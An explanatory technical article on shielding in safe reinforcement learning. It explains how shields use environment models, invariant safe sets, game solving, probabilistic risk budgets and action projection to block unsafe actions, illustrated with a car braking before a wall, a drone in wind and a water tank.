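# Shielding and model-based verification of reinforcement learning actions: how it works, why it is hard to scale, and what neurosymbolic methods add

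## What a shield does and what it needs to know

Shielding keeps a reinforcement learning agent out of states that its designers have declared unsafe. A shield is software that checks each of the agent's actions against a model of the environment before the action takes effect. It allows the action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes another. The agent may be a neural network that nobody can analyse, but the shield needs a model that a computer can reason about exactly, such as a table of transitions or a set of equations. Most of the difficulty with shielding comes from this requirement, because such models are hard to write down and reasoning about them soon takes a lot of computation.

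### Reinforcement learning, and a car in front of a wall

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which is now usually a neural network, and learns by adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. To find out which actions lead to high reward, the agent has to explore, which means trying some actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Every learning algorithm mixes exploration with exploitation, which means using what the agent has already learned.

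The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. Many authors add an initial state s₀. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each action a probability π(a | s), and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. It normally does not know P and must learn from the transitions it experiences.

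The example throughout is a car driving straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Its action is an acceleration between −8 m/s² (full braking) and +4 m/s² (full throttle). The policy chooses an action every 0.5 seconds, and the car holds that acceleration until the next choice. A state is unsafe if the car has reached the wall and is still moving. Under full braking the car needs v²/(2 × 8) = v²/16 metres to stop, so it can stop in time if and only if v² ≤ 16d. Suppose that d = 30 and v = 20. The car can still stop in time, because it needs 25 of its 30 metres. The policy, which was rewarded for speed in training, proposes +4 m/s².

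### Penalties, cost constraints and blocking

Penalizing crashes with a large negative reward cannot prevent them during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by crashing. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated delivery drone that lost reward whenever it hit a building or a second drone. Without a shield, the drone collided many times before it learned to avoid collisions, whereas with a shield it never collided and reached a similar reward in a fraction of the time. In a simulator, the main benefit is faster training, but on a street, preventing the collisions would matter more.

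The penalty also gives no guarantee after training, because it is only one term in a sum. Suppose a crash loses 1,000 points, and late braking gains one point per trip at a crash risk of one in 10,000. The expected loss is 0.1 points, less than the gain, so a policy that maximises expected return should brake late. A larger penalty can change that result, but the policy still trades crash risk against other rewards. The network may also not have learned what its designers meant. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with experiments, lists the usual failures as reward functions that overlook some detail and trained policies that cope badly with states unlike those they met in training. In its experiments, unshielded agents that had to balance a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor kept violating the safety limits even after learning had converged.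 This is limited evidence about penalties, because the rewards in those tasks were for staying near a target and included no explicit term for violations.

A second response leaves the reward alone and keeps a separate account of unsafe events. The usual form, as Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is the constrained Markov decision process. The designer adds a cost function C and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

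E[Σ δᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b,

where b is a budget and δ a discount factor for costs. Reward can no longer buy extra collisions beyond the budget, at least on paper. But the constraint bounds an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash on particular runs. Discounting opens a further loophole, which Goodall and colleagues point out: the policy can lower its cost by pushing violations into the future. With δ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision now. Training is no safer either. A common solution method multiplies the cost by a weight and raises the weight whenever the policy overspends, and under this method the policy often swings in and out of the permitted region while it learns.

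Both of these approaches have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues see them as promising where an unsafe action does no major damage. Where it does, the remaining option is to block the action before it happens, which requires a model.

### The shield's loop

At every step, the shield observes the state, uses the safety model to work out where the proposed action could lead, and passes or changes the action. For the car, the safety model is two equations. Holding an acceleration a for half a second changes the speed from v to v + 0.5a and the distance from d to d − 0.5v − 0.125a. The proposed +4 would leave the car 19.5 metres from the wall at 22 m/s. It would then need 484/16 = 30.25 metres to stop, so no later action could prevent a crash, and the shield rejects +4. It would also reject coasting, which leaves 20 metres when the car needs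 25. Full braking passes because it leaves 21 metres at 16 m/s, and the car then needs only 256/16 = 16 metres to stop.

So the shield must check more than whether the next state is a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall. The paper also requires minimum interference, meaning that a shield should forbid only actions that could endanger safety.

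The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987, a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the controllers beneath it. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields under that name in 2015 to enforce safety properties at run time in reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to learning agents in a paper at the 2018 AAAI conference. The same year, Fulton and Platzer independently developed a similar method called justified speculative control. It uses a theorem prover to establish which control actions are safe in a system with continuous motion, then lets the agent choose freely among them. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method also monitors whether the transitions the agent observes agree with the model used in the proof.

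### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the agent's choice and overrides it if necessary. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods in their survey by what happens to the action, and their categories fit this division well. Masking is a form of pre-shielding, while replacement and projection are forms of post-shielding.

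Suppose the car's policy chooses among four accelerations, −8, −4, 0 and +4. Masking removes 0 and +4, so the agent chooses between −8 and −4 (−4 only just passes, since 324 ≤ 328). If the network had given the four actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, masking rescales the probabilities of the two remaining actions to 0.5 each. Replacement lets the network propose +4 and then substitutes a safe action, such as full braking or a random draw from the safe actions. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. Over the continuous range from −8 to +4, that action is slightly gentler braking than −4, by a calculation that belongs with the methods for continuous actions.

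The choice between masking and replacement depends partly on convenience. Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have versions that accept one. Masking also requires knowing the safety of many actions at once, whereas replacement can check only the proposed action and keep one safe alternative in reserve. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one whose policy is already trained and has no information about the shield.

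The forms also differ in which actions the agent explores. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries those borderline actions far more often than the ones inside. Replacement with a random safe action spreads the trials evenly. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three forms on the quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three kept the quadrotor safe, but replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. One stabilisation task with six state variables is too little evidence for a general ranking.

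When a shield overrides an action, the learning algorithm has to credit the resulting reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. If the agent proposed +4 and the car braked, Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the braking. The quadrotor experiments support this only in part. Crediting the executed action seemed to help with projection and hurt with replacement, and both forms did best when the algorithm credited the agent's proposal and subtracted a penalty each time the shield intervened. Penalties can therefore help training, but the shield has to stay on afterward because, as Alshiekh and colleagues observe, even an agent that receives them may retain unsafe actions in its final policy.

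### The invariant safe set

The test v² ≤ 16d did a lot of work above. It picks out a set of states with a special property, and almost every method for building shields comes down to finding a set of this kind or checking that the agent can get back to one. A set of states is an invariant safe set if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains the initial states.
2. No step leaves it. More exactly, every state in the set offers at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set, and the shield permits only such actions.
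3. It contains no unsafe state.

Safety then follows by induction, because the agent starts inside the set, each permitted step keeps it inside, and no state in the set is unsafe. Game theorists call the largest such set the winning region, and control engineers call such a set control-invariant.

The car's set meets the conditions. It contains the starting state, because 400 ≤ 480. Full braking over x metres lowers v² by 16x. It also brings the car x metres closer to the wall, which lowers 16d by 16x, so the inequality still holds and the second condition is met. At the wall, where d = 0, the inequality holds only if v = 0, so the set contains no crash.

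Smaller invariant sets can also be sound. A more cautious designer might use v² ≤ 8d, which the car can maintain by braking at only 4 m/s². That set contains no crash either, but at 30 metres it caps the speed at about 15.5 m/s, where the larger set allows 21.9. A car travelling at 20 m/s would already be outside it, and the first condition would fail. Under the definitions used by Krasowski and colleagues, a check may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. Most practical shields reject some safe actions because the exact set is too hard to compute. For a finite system, a computer can find the exact set by repeatedly discarding states from which the agent cannot be sure of staying inside, until there are none left to discard.

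If the agent starts outside every such set, no shield can be computed. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement in that case, if possible. If the agent strays outside during operation, they suggest a fallback such as braking or landing.

### Checking an action or verifying a policy

A designer could instead try to prove, before deployment, that the trained policy never leads to an unsafe state. The proof has to cover every state the policy might reach, and if the policy is a neural network, this requires reasoning about the network itself. The proof holds only for fixed weights, so it no longer applies once further training changes them. It also doesn't guarantee safety during training, which is why Krasowski and colleagues exclude methods that only verify finished policies from their survey.

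A shield checks only whether a given action is safe in the current state. It treats the policy as a black box, so the guarantee holds for a random policy at the start of training as well as for the final one, and the designer can retrain the network without redoing any proof. However, the shield must run for as long as the agent does and must return each answer in time, which for the car means within half a second at most. Checking an action may still require a lot of computation about the future. Some methods do nearly all of it in advance and only look up the result at runtime, while others simulate the future at every step.

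### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

What "safe" means in that question depends on how the model treats uncertainty. A worst-case guarantee covers everything the model allows to happen, however improbable. In the drone demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues computed the shield as though the second drone were trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. The drawback is that such a shield can be too restrictive. If the model allows sensors to fail at every step, for example, there may be no safe action left.

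A probabilistic guarantee accepts a small risk. The usual definition counts an action as safe if the agent, behaving as carefully as possible afterwards, can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a threshold ε. The horizon h is needed because an event with a small probability at every step will eventually happen, so over unlimited time the requirement becomes almost as strict as the worst-case one. Könighofer and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps with a drone that the wind could push off course. With ε = 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With the two looser shields, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone, and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

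Under this definition, a shield can approve each action in a run and still let the run's total risk far exceed the threshold. Suppose a task has four steps, a risky action leads to disaster with probability 0.1, a cautious action carries no risk, and the threshold ε is also 0.1. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could be cautious from then on. An agent that takes it all four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. Goodall and colleagues describe a fix in which the shield treats ε as a limit on the risk of the entire run and tracks how much of it remains.

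Both kinds of guarantee are about the safety model, and they hold in the real world only as far as the model does. The model need not be detailed. It can ignore the car's destination, its fuel and the passengers' comfort, and it can replace exact dynamics with ranges, provided that those ranges include everything relevant to safety that the real system might do. Goodall and colleagues tie the strength of the guarantee to what the designer knows: a conservative abstraction supports worst-case claims, known transition probabilities support numerical bounds on risk, and a model learned from data supports only claims that hold with high confidence or that rest on empirical calibration. The guarantee also depends on the shield receiving correct inputs. A shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision" and still let the car hit an obstacle that the camera failed to recognise.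 The car's safety also depends on the assumed braking deceleration of 8 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, but a shield that applies v² ≤ 16d would allow it to come within 25 metres of the wall at that speed.

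## Computing a shield for a finite set of states

The car's invariant safe set came from a formula for braking distance. Few environments have such a formula, but if an environment has finitely many states, a computer can find the largest invariant safe set by search. The result is exact for the model, and adding probabilities to the same search yields shields that allow a small risk.

### Turning a safety rule into a game

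The designer starts with a rule, which may concern more than the current state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To reduce wear on the valve, each new setting must also last at least three seconds. Whether closing the valve now would break this last requirement depends on when the valve opened, which cannot be determined from the water level alone.

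Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Half of the valve rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. A standard translation turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and stores just enough about the past to detect a violation. For the valve, it stores the current setting and how much longer that setting must last. The translation works for safety rules, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because a drone that has not arrived yet may still arrive later.

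Next, the algorithm pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the model. Each state in this product includes the relevant history, so individual states can again be classed as safe or unsafe. The tank's model tracks only the water level and omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is learning to reduce but which doesn't affect safety. The product has 602 states. One of them represents every case in which the tank does something the model rules out, such as losing five litres in a second. The algorithm counts that state as a win for the agent, so the guarantee holds only while the tank behaves as the model allows.

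The product then serves as the board for a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment, treated as an opponent, picks any outcome that the model allows. The agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm works backwards from the losing positions:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark every other state in which each action has at least one outcome that is already marked.
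3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if all its outcomes are unmarked. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, since otherwise step 2 would have marked it. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation takes time linear in the size of the game's graph.

For the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow without any outflow would add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The algorithm computes both limits automatically. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield built this way blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

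### A small grid by hand

Suppose a drone flies over a grid with three columns, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, and three rows, A to C from south to north. A building stands along the whole eastern edge. The air north of row C is calm and open, and a drone that reaches it is permanently safe. At each step, the drone can hover or fly one cell north. In either case, a gust from the west may also push it one cell east.

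The first pass marks cells where both actions could end in the building. It marks A3 and B3, because a gust could push the drone into the building whether it hovers or flies north. It does not mark C3, because flying north takes the drone past the building. The second pass marks A2, because a gust could push the drone into A3 if it hovers or into B3 if it flies north. The third pass marks nothing new, since from A1 the drone can fly north to B1 or B2, both unmarked. The table shows the resulting shield.

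| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row C | hover, north | hover, north | north |
| Row B | hover, north | north | dangerous (pass 1) |
| Row A | north | dangerous (pass 2) | dangerous (pass 1) |

A2 does not touch the building, and a drone there crashes only if two gusts come in a row. The algorithm marks A2 anyway, because the opponent can choose a gust at every step. If the drone had to start in A2, no worst-case shield would exist.

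### Cutting the car's states into cells

Distance and speed vary continuously, so the car has infinitely many states and the algorithm cannot list them. The usual solution is to divide the states into rectangular cells and play the game on the cells. An action leads from a cell to every cell it could reach from some state in that cell. This is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every transition that can happen and possibly some that cannot. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which presents a tool for computing shields on such grids, states the theorem that justifies the method: a shield for the cells, applied to the cell containing the current state, is also a shield for the original system.

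Using cells makes the shield more cautious, because it must treat every state in a cell like the worst one. For example, if the cells are 0.5 metres by 0.25 m/s and the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² leaves it 20.5 metres from the wall at 18 m/s. This action only just passed the exact test (324 ≤ 328), but the resulting state shares its cell with states at the same distance and speeds of almost 18.25 m/s. Since 18.25² is about 333, which is more than 328, a car at those speeds can no longer stop in time. The algorithm must therefore mark the cell as dangerous and block −4, which leaves full braking as the only one of the car's four accelerations still allowed.

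Halving both sides of the cells still does not make −4 pass the check, because 18.125² is about 328.5, slightly over the limit. It also quadruples the number of cells, so a table for distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 40 m/s would grow from 32,000 cells to 128,000. Each additional state variable multiplies the total again.

Rounding errors can also accumulate from step to step. Suppose the slowest cells cover all speeds from 0 to 0.25 m/s. A braking car in such a cell may still be creeping forward, so it might roll just across the edge into the next cell and stop there. The grid records only that its speed is below 0.25 m/s, so in the game it can creep forward again. The opponent can repeat this until the car reaches the wall, so the algorithm marks every cell as dangerous. Giving stationary cars their own cells solves the problem.

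In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) explain that a coarse grid is rarely good enough and a fine one usually takes too much computation, partly because rectangles fit badly against a slanted or curved boundary. They therefore change the coordinates before drawing the grid. For the car, one could replace the distance d with the spare distance d − v²/16, so that the boundary of the safe set becomes a straight line along the edges of cells. In their three case studies, such transformations outperformed the standard method by several orders of magnitude, although in two of the three they relied on knowledge of the system to find a suitable transformation.

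### Allowing some risk

If the designer knows how likely each outcome is, the shield need not treat the environment as an opponent. Let r_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that the agent can achieve from state s. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, r₀(s) = 0 and

r_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{h−1}(s′).

Dynamic programming computes the values for one step, then two, and so on up to h. The work grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The risk of action a in state s is the expected value of r_{h−1} in the next state, which is the sum on the right without the minimum. The shield permits a if that risk is at most ε.

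Suppose a gust hits the drone with probability 0.1 at each step, and let h = 3. In B3, flying north has the lowest risk, 0.1. In A3, the drone must survive two such steps, so its lowest risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Flying north from A2 has a risk of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because one gust must push the drone into B3 and a second must hit it there. Hovering in A2 has a risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028. With ε = 0.02, the shield lets a drone start in A2 but makes it fly north.

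In A3 and B3, no action meets the threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that permits the least risky actions in such states. This keeps the agent moving, but the risk of those actions exceeds ε.

Some shields use a relative threshold and block an action if its risk is more than a given multiple of the lowest risk among the available actions. If one of those actions has zero risk, the shield blocks every action with nonzero risk, as a worst-case shield would.

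### How permitted risks add up

A shield can approve every action and still let the total risk exceed the threshold, as in the example with four risky choices, where the total risk was 34% and the threshold was 10%. The drone's shield has the same weakness. With ε = 0.02, it permits hovering in B2, at a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and if no gust comes, it permits hovering again at the next step. A policy that always hovers there will eventually drift into B3, where its risk is at least 0.1, five times the threshold.

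Könighofer and colleagues, who devised the example with four choices, discuss two alternatives. The shield could refuse the risky action, which works in the example but in general leads to states where the shield blocks every action. Or it could allow the risky action only if the agent has not taken it before. They note that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and count past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong. They therefore keep the per-step threshold and accept that it does not bound the total risk.

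Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any tolerated total risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which every shield either allows some unsafe policy or interferes with some safe one. In an example equivalent to theirs, the wind carries a drone into the left or the right street with equal probability. In each street, the drone can land safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The designer tolerates a total risk of 0.5.

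A policy that takes the shortcut in only one street, left or right, is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When a drone in the left street selects the shortcut, the shield cannot determine what the same policy would have done in the right street. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with an acceptable policy, but if it permits the shortcut in both streets, it also permits the policy that always crashes. Worst-case shields avoid this problem because they allow no risk in either street, so what they permit in one never depends on the other.

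Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions about the branches the agent did not take. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on those branches. It adds up the extra risks the agent has taken so far, each weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and blocks any further risk that would push the sum over the limit. In the example with four choices and a limit of 0.1, the first risky action uses up the full 0.1. A second would bring the sum to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.1. But the shield fails in the example with two streets, where it permits both shortcuts because each counts for 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

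The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the riskiest possible actions in the other branches. It guarantees the limit, but it blocks both shortcuts in the two-street example. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

Some shields fall between these extremes, permitting one shortcut and blocking the other. Such a shield guarantees that the limit is met and cannot permit anything more without losing that guarantee. Heck and colleagues build these shields step by step from records of what agents have tried. They add a recorded choice to the permitted ones if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order matters, since permitting the left shortcut first rules out the right one. A shield can also grow during training,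 provided that it changes only between episodes. If it changed within an episode, a drone in the left street could get the left shortcut approved while there, a drone in the right street could get the right one approved, and the shield would again allow the policy that always crashes. The main drawback is that a permissive shield may need a very large set of recorded choices.

### A risk budget for the whole run

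Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total risk in a different way, by making the agent plan its risks in advance. They add a number q to every state, which they call the safety level and which works as a risk budget. The run starts with q = p, where p is the highest total risk the designer will accept. At each step, the agent picks an action and also states a budget q′(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice only if

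- the expected next budget, Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′), is at most q, and
- each q′(s′) is at least the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from s′.

An unsafe state has a lowest achievable risk of 1, so any run that reaches such a state must arrive with a budget of 1. The budget starts at p and never rises on average, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed p, however long the run lasts.

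With four choices and p = 0.1, an agent that takes the risky action must assign a budget of 1 to disaster, which has probability 0.1, so this uses its whole budget. It must then assign 0 to survival and be cautious from then on. In the two streets with p = 0.5, the agent can assign 1 to the left street and 0 to the right, or the reverse, before the wind determines the outcome. The method avoids the dilemma of Heck and colleagues by requiring the agent to tell the shield in advance what it intends to do in each branch. Their proof concerns shields that receive only the agent's history and current choice.

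Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit, if the shield uses the exact lowest risks. For runs of unlimited length, a computer can usually only approximate these risks. Plain value iteration, which applies the equation for r_h repeatedly, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early gives risks that are too low and a shield that is too lenient. The method therefore uses variants of value iteration that compute upper bounds, which preserve the safety guarantee. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, the best reward under the shield approaches the true optimum as the bounds tighten.

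They tested the shield with proximal policy optimization (PPO) in six small simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to cross a bridge over lava on a 20-by-20 grid with a risk of at most 1%. The largest was a version of Pacman with one ghost, which had over 100,000 states even with the coins removed from the safety model. The shielded agent stayed within the risk limit throughout training in every task, and it earned close to the maximum reward in the four tasks with bombs or lava. Two common methods that use cost constraints, constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the limits, but neither optimised the reward in all the tasks. The comparison favours the shield, because it had a full model of the safety-relevant dynamics from the start, while the other two methods had to learn from experience.

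### What shields do to learning

Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm can still converge when a shield changes the environment that the agent experiences. The shield and the environment can be combined into a single Markov decision process, and any algorithm that converges on such processes in general also converges on this one. The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, for instance, it must know how long the valve has to keep its setting. The shield's corrections must also follow a rule that stays fixed over time, so the argument does not apply while a designer is adjusting the threshold during training, an option that Könighofer and colleagues mention.

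A shield's effect on learning speed has to be measured, because convergence concerns only where learning ends up. In the 2017 experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents tended to learn faster in two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to learning. A desktop computer needed at most about two seconds to compute the shields for the other four tasks.

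In one of the grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, the shield's design affected the final policy. The robot learned the best path when it proposed three ranked actions at each step, the shield took the first safe one, and blocked proposals carried no penalty. With penalties, or with only one proposal per step, it learned a worse path. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, however, penalizing blocked proposals helped, so the effect of penalties seems to depend on the task.

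Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield sped up learning so much in their two-drone task because avoiding the second drone was the hard part. The shield took care of that, so the agent had to learn only the delivery route. This benefit had limits in their windy task, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions, as expected, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster than both the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of 0, which had to take the detour.

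They computed these shields with Tempest, a program built on the probabilistic model checker Storm. Until recently, anyone using Tempest in a learning experiment had to extract its output by hand and write code to connect it to the agent. Pranger and Könighofer have now released TempestPy, a library that does this in Python, the language most of the field uses. The user supplies a model in the modelling language PRISM, a safety property and a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then masks or replaces actions during training. The user still has to write the model, which can take considerable effort and expertise. To help beginners, Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds whose models the software writes automatically.

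They demonstrated the library on two of these worlds and averaged the results over five training runs. In the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava and had a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction a tile tilted. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. By their definition of risk, however, the threshold applies to each action separately, so it does not limit the number of falls over a whole run.

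In the second world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. The shield had a threshold of 0 and assumed the adversary could move in any way. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and its reward stayed low.

Shields can also slow learning. In the tests of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the two with lava, probably in part because it has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. The comparison in the lava tasks also favors plain PPO, which immediately learned to head straight for the goal by a route that breaks the risk limit. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield keeps the agent out of unsafe states, where it may otherwise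 learn something general.

All of these tests took place in small simulated worlds, and the shields came from researchers who develop shielding methods. The worlds are small partly because of a limit in the tools, since Tempest still has to list every state of the model.

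## Projecting continuous actions onto a safe set

The shields in the previous section classify each action in each state as safe or unsafe, which works only if the agent has a finite list of actions. A car's acceleration, however, can take any value between −8 and +4 m/s². For continuous actions like this, the designer uses inequalities to define the set of safe actions. A shield that uses projection then executes the safe action closest to the policy's output.

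### The closest safe action

Let u be the proposed action, written as a vector with one entry for each control, such as acceleration and steering angle. The shield looks for the action u′ that solves

minimise ½‖u′ − u‖², subject to u′ being safe in the current state.

If u is safe, then u′ = u. Otherwise the answer depends on the shape of the safe set. In the simplest case, an action is safe if it satisfies one linear inequality, nᵀu′ ≥ b, where the vector n and the number b may depend on the state. The shortest path from an unsafe u to the boundary runs at right angles to it, which is the direction of n. The solution therefore has the form u′ = u + λn, and substituting this into nᵀu′ = b gives λ = (b − nᵀu)/‖n‖². A single formula covers both safe and unsafe proposals:

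u′ = u + max(0, b − nᵀu) · n/‖n‖².

The car has one control, its acceleration a, and the shield must keep the next state inside the set v² ≤ 16d. Substituting the next speed and distance gives

(v + 0.5a)² ≤ 16(d − 0.5v − 0.125a).

At 30 metres and 20 m/s, this condition becomes 0.25a² + 22a + 80 ≤ 0, which holds for accelerations between about −84.2 and −3.80 m/s². The brakes deliver at most 8 m/s², so the safe range is −8 to −3.80. The limit a ≤ −3.80 fits the general form with n = −1 and b = 3.80, so the formula changes the proposed +4 to 4 − (3.80 + 4) = −3.80. Replacing the proposed action with full braking would give −8, and masking would leave a choice between −8 and −4.

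Projection changes the proposed action as little as possible, but it can leave fewer safe actions at the next step. After braking at 3.80 m/s², the car is on the edge of its invariant safe set, where full braking is the only safe action. If it had braked fully instead, it could next choose any acceleration from −8 to −2.77 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where projection quickly shrank the set of safe actions when an agent made a few unsafe proposals in a row. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the set.

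Rounding errors also matter at the edge of the safe set. The unrounded limit is about −3.8005, so braking at 3.80 leaves the car with 0.6 millimetres less room than it needs to stop. The car is then outside the invariant set, and at the next step no acceleration within its range satisfies the inequality. Krasowski and colleagues found in practice that small numerical errors made the optimisation infeasible, so they had to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a fail-safe controller.

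With several linear inequalities, the shield generally has to solve a quadratic program, minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. Correcting for one inequality at a time may not find the closest safe action. Suppose two controls must satisfy u₁ ≤ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, and the policy proposes (1, 0). Applying the formula to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0 gives (0.5, −0.5), and then applying it to u₁ ≤ 0 gives (0, −0.5). That action is safe, but (0, 0) is also safe and closer to the proposal.

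Solvers handle these quadratic programs in polynomial time, and the solution is unique because the safe set is convex. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the safe set has two separate parts and is no longer convex. A proposal to drive straight ahead may then be equally close to both parts, and finding the closest safe action becomes harder.

### Control barrier functions

The inequalities have to come from a model of the system. One common source is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car, h = 16d − v² works. The shield keeps h from dropping below zero by limiting how fast it may fall:

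∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

Here f(s) + g(s)a is the rate at which the state changes, where f(s) describes how the system moves without control and g(s) describes the effect of the action. Multiplying by the gradient ∇h(s) gives the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, and designers often use α(h) = κh with a positive constant κ. The value of h can therefore fall quickly while it is large, but it cannot fall at all on the boundary.

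The car's distance changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate a, so h changes at the rate −16v − 2va. In the example state h = 80, and the condition becomes −320 − 40a ≥ −80κ, or a ≤ 2κ − 8. The car must brake at 6 m/s² or more if κ = 1 per second, and at 4 m/s² or more if κ = 2 per second. A smaller κ therefore makes the shield intervene earlier.

The condition applies at every instant, but the car holds each acceleration for half a second. With κ = 3, the shield would permit an acceleration of −2 m/s². Half a second later, the car would be travelling at 19 m/s, 20.25 metres from the wall, and would need 22.6 metres to stop. The designer must account for the time between decisions when choosing κ, or directly test the state at the end of the step.

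To use this method, the designer must know the dynamics and have a suitable h. The dynamics must also be control-affine, meaning the action enters them linearly, as in f(s) + g(s)a. The safety condition is then linear in the action, so the shield needs only the closed formula or a quadratic program. If the model has bounded errors, the condition must hold for the worst of them.

Finding h is the difficult part, and it takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that a barrier function can guarantee safety indefinitely in a static environment. They add that such functions are hard to find when obstacles move, often exclude many safe states, and are hard to reconcile with limits on the controls.

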